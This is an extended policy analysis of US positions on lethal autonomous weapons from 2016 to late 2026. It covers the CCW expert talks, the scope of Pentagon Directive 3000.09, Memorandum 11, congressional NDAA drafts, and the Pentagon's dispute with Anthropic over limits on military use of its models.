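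If the duty to judge proportionality belongs to the commander, the machine does not need to make that judgment, because the commander makes it before launch. This answers a simple version of the objection that machines cannot judge proportionality.

A commander's assessment of a target can go out of date. An apartment block with a mortar on its roof may be empty at noon and full of families by three. This seldom matters for a bomb that lands within a minute of the decision, but a weapon that can wait for hours and select when to strike may do so in circumstances that no person has assessed.

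A defender of the manual could argue that a commander who launches such a weapon without knowing who might return has already broken the existing rules. That is probably right in clear cases, so IHL does constrain autonomous weapons by limiting where and for how long a commander may responsibly use one. However, IHL does not specify the hours, the area or the acceptable uncertainty. Each armed force would set its own limits, and an adversary or a court would have trouble proving that it had chosen badly. The ICRC considers IHL insufficient for the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

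Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, described a related disagreement to reporters in March 2026. Supporters of new rules see an accountability gap because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. The manual starts from the same fact but concludes that there is no gap. The manual's view is more convincing when a commander was reckless. It is much less clear whom a court could hold responsible when everyone took reasonable care and the software still did something nobody expected.

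The delegation went further than Recommendation 23 in one respect, saying that human rights law and national law would play a vital role in any use of LAWS for policing, border control or crowd control.

### The proposal on weapons reviews

The delegation had one concrete proposal of its own. In November 2014 Meier suggested that states discuss how they evaluate new weapons, and hoped that this might produce an agreed set of best practices in time for the 2016 Review Conference. Progress must have been slow, because in April 2016 he asked that conference to begin work on the document. It would describe a comprehensive review process, covering policy, technical, legal and operational practice, for any state that decided to develop LAWS or another weapon using advanced technology. It would not be legally binding, and Meier said it would not endorse LAWS.

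Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not explain how to review a weapon, and few states were known to conduct reviews regularly. A shared guide might have brought some of them up to a better standard. States could also have worked on it while they were still arguing about definitions.

Critics thought it far too little. In another paper of April 2016, the campaign group Article 36 argued that national reviews were necessary but not sufficient. A state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The American legal argument also limited what reviews could achieve, because if existing law contains no specific restriction on autonomy, as the delegation maintained, even very thorough reviewers will not find one.

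A voluntary guide could also make a duty look optional. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) raised the same concern about a draft that listed weapons reviews among measures "in addition to" states' legal obligations. The organization objected that the reviews are a legal obligation for many states.

### The Fifth Review Conference, December 2016

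Two months after the White House report, the Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, and scheduled it to meet for ten days in 2017. The United States had wanted more discussion without a commitment to any result, and the new group provided that. The conference did not order the separate document on weapons reviews. The group's August session was cancelled for lack of money, so it first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. One of them affirms the duty to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it does so in a sentence or two rather than in the manual Meier had wanted.

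The group's task grew slowly after that. In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time to begin negotiating" a binding instrument. That November the parties asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025).

### After the Seventh Review Conference

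The experts adopted those elements on September 4, 2026, after the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The clearest evidence of that position is a US working paper of November 4, summarized in the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States wanted a nonbinding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority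 is enough, had voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's parties to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

The Review Conference opened on November 16 and ran into the early hours of November 21. It told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether it should be a binding protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that called this a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The US share of the blame is hard to measure because the final document does not name the states that objected. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) holds both countries responsible for weakening the text but writes that it was Russia that refused the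 word "negotiate" on the last night. He favors a treaty and thinks states will now have to seek one elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already pointed to a route inside the convention, under which a majority of the parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference.

The United States still holds much of its 2016 position. A 2024 US submission to the UN starts from the view that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" for LAWS, and the United States still prefers guidance to binding rules. It relies less on the argument that a decision would be premature, and now says that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It has also moved beyond weapons reviews by joining other states in proposing draft articles on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. It no longer refuses to define LAWS. The experts' elements describe a system that can identify, select and engage a target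 without an operator's intervention, and they exclude weapons for which a person has decided the specific target and the timing of the attack. They would therefore exclude most homing munitions, as Meier wanted, but might cover Patriot in its automatic mode, since the description depends on what a weapon does and not on whether it is new. The elements also place the weapons under responsible human command and control, with suitable limits on targets, duration and area.

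## Whether a government-wide policy was ever written

Ten years after Recommendation 23, no administration has published a government-wide policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The policy that American diplomats described in Geneva belonged to a single department, and it still does. Two presidents have since signed memorandums on AI that apply to most national security agencies, but both memorandums left the approval of weapons to the Pentagon.

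### Who falls outside the directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to the secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff and the department's other components, including the National Security Agency. It does not cover the CIA, the FBI or the border agencies of the Department of Homeland Security. Even a policy for the whole executive branch would not bind state and local police.

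The law on killing is different outside war. In an armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack an enemy combatant because of his status, even if he is asleep or driving away from the front. Under human rights law and the US Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Tennessee v. Garner*, a border officer may generally shoot a smuggler who is running back toward the river only to stop a serious threat to someone's life or safety.

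This changes what a machine would have to do. A weapon built for soldiers might only need to recognize a type of tank, but one built for border officers would have to judge what a person was about to do and whether anything short of killing would stop them. A gun that passed the Pentagon's senior review could be unlawful at the border, even with the same software. The policy gap may be mostly theoretical so far for border and police agencies, since officers who must justify each shot have little use for a weapon that picks its own targets. The CIA is a more pressing case because, as Human Rights Watch noted, it has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The law governing a CIA strike depends on whether the strike is part of an armed conflict, which governments often dispute.

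### What became of the 2016 draft

The agencies drafting a policy in October 2016 left little public record of their work. The Pentagon's 2017 amendment to its directive did not extend it to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service cites two US government papers from 2018, one on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous functions and one on the human role in using them. Several agencies presumably agreed on the wording, but the papers explain and defend American policy without setting rules for any agency. In December 2020 President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies, but its principles did not apply to national security and defense.

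Human Rights Watch found in 2023 that there was "still no US government-wide policy" on autonomous weapons and their use in law enforcement, border control and other settings outside armed conflict. The Obama administration may have run out of time, or the agencies may have finished a policy and classified it. The second explanation seems less likely, because McDonough had said that the administration wanted its policy to lead the world toward a code of conduct, which would require other governments to be able to read it.

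### Four later documents

To satisfy Recommendation 23, a later document would have to be a single policy, bind the whole government, cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and require compliance with IHL. None of the four main candidates meets all of these conditions.

| Document | Single policy? | Binds the whole government? | Covers both kinds of weapon? | Requires compliance with IHL? |
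|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | Yes, for one department | No | Yes, apart from exclusions such as mines and cyber weapons | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No, a set of international principles | No | Partly, as military uses of AI and autonomy | Yes, but the declaration is not legally binding |
| National security memorandum and framework, October 2024 (rescinded in June 2026) | No, general rules on AI | National security agencies only | Partly, where a weapon uses AI | Mainly through a general duty to obey the law |
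| Memorandum 11, June 2026 | No, it orders several policies | National security agencies only | Only by ordering an update of the directive | Not by name, only as part of "applicable laws" |

The Department of Defense directive comes close to the recommended policy, but it is not government-wide. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called the reissue the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The reissued directive still applied only to the Department of Defense.

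The State Department published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on November 9, 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those states agree that their armed forces should, among other things, carry out legal reviews, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. This is probably the closest the United States has come to McDonough's code of conduct. But it is a promise to other governments about armed forces, and it does not apply to the CIA or the Border Patrol.

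President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 came closer to a government-wide policy. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarizes it as establishing governance frameworks and partnerships for responsible use. The framework issued alongside it applied to AI in national security systems across many agencies, including the CIA. It barred agencies from removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. A CIA drone program that used AI for such estimates would therefore have had to follow a rule set outside the agency.

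Still, the framework governed AI rather than weapons, so an older missile that finds its target with a simple seeker might fall outside it. The framework also had no equivalent of the Pentagon's two senior reviews, and it lasted only about nineteen months.

### What Memorandum 11 orders

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, rescinding Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum applies to what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. That could include parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

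The order on weapons is much narrower. It gives the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. Separate paragraphs require a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, with the policy to come from a different committee and the budget office. Each national security agency must then revise its own guidance. A CIA officer looking for the rules on an autonomous weapon might have to consult three or four documents, which is roughly what the word "single" in Recommendation 23 was meant to prevent.

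The memorandum never mentions IHL, but this has no direct legal effect, since IHL is among the "applicable laws" that AI systems must follow in wartime. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that is stricter than the directive, because a loitering drone that has lost its radio link can't be monitored or corrected. The drafters probably had chatbots and data systems in mind more than drones. But the update must be consistent with this part of the memorandum, so the Pentagon will have to decide what controllability means for a weapon designed to work without a link.

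CSIS points out that the directive is on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The department's rules already require it to update or cancel a directive within ten years. An annual review could fix mistakes sooner, but a weapon that takes five years to develop could pass its first senior review under one set of rules and face different rules before fielding.

Human Rights Watch's 2023 finding therefore still appears to hold. The classified annex might contain rules on weapons outside the Pentagon, but the public cannot check.

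### Whether the Pentagon issued the update

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, described the existing directive as current and still listed revising the review requirements among the remedies under debate. There was no public sign of a new text by December 2, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the department's plans for a new military headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems without mentioning the directive. If the update exists, its changes are therefore unknown.

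Congress should learn of any change to the directive before the public does, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the reasons. The department published the 2012, 2017 and 2023 versions, so a long delay seems more likely than a secret directive.

The Pentagon is building the command that would use these weapons. Vincent reports that it plans to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1 of that year. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

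### The arguments over speed

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the June memorandum as a way to give the armed forces and intelligence agencies the best AI while ensuring that they use it responsibly. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy on this technology outdated within six months.

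The case for fast reviews is strongest for weapons that rely on machine learning. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces gain from retraining such systems on fresh battlefield data, but that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. A drone trained in March to recognize an enemy vehicle may need retraining in April because the enemy has covered its vehicles with netting. If the review takes until June, crews spend two months with a drone that fails to recognize its targets or mistakes something else for them.

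According to the same article, faster paperwork would not solve this, because even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to detect. The article's proposal is to place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development. The companies could decide when to ask for advice and whether to take it, which makes the idea easy to accept but limits what it can guarantee. Formal reviews would still have to catch whatever the advisers missed or the companies ignored.

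Some of the delay may come from misunderstanding. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under Biden argued in War on the Rocks that many people in the department had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. If so, a clearer explanation would correct the misunderstanding without removing any checks.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, made the fullest objection to a rushed update in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that either could end American access to bases or airspace in allied countries. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident deliberately. For instance, it might feed false signals to a hastily fielded drone based in an allied country so that the drone struck a village there. If the host government then closed the American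 airfield, the adversary would not need to destroy it.

This argument should matter even to someone who cares only about military strength. It is weakened by the fact that Gallego was objecting to a text nobody outside the Pentagon had seen. The memorandum does not order weaker testing, and its assurance section calls for "rigorous" security and functionality measures. Gallego asked six questions, including whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and set a deadline of June 26. He had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS in mid-June.

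Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work. Commanders have strong reason to avoid a drone that attacks their own troops, but a weaker incentive to avoid one that reliably hits tanks and may also hit civilian tractors. Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully pass a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

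### Who sets the rules

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier can set its own limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive thought today's AI was too unreliable to power such weapons. Hegseth had instructed the department in January to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and in February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits. Memorandum 11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially modify a system that the armed forces depend on.

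Under that approach, the law and the government's own policies limit how the armed forces use such software. The directive is the main policy on autonomous weapons, and the executive branch can rewrite it on its own, which is one reason Congress became more interested in 2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, set standards for testing, and create a database of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of autonomous systems and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, though the department's budget request would cut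 that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. The new policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. That would address part of the accountability problem that the 2016 report left out, although identifying a person does not establish whether they could have foreseen what the software did.

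Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Senate text does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the senior reviews in an emergency. Existing law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver and how long it should last, but not to report when a waiver runs longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues suggest closing that gap and making any detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

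Neither version appeared to have become law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* tracks the House bill, H.R. 8800, as far as floor debate, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still refers to the Senate bill as S. 4784. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which a president can reopen with one paragraph. But the autonomous weapons provisions in both bills are written for the Department of Defense, and would leave the CIA and the border agencies in the same position as in 2016.
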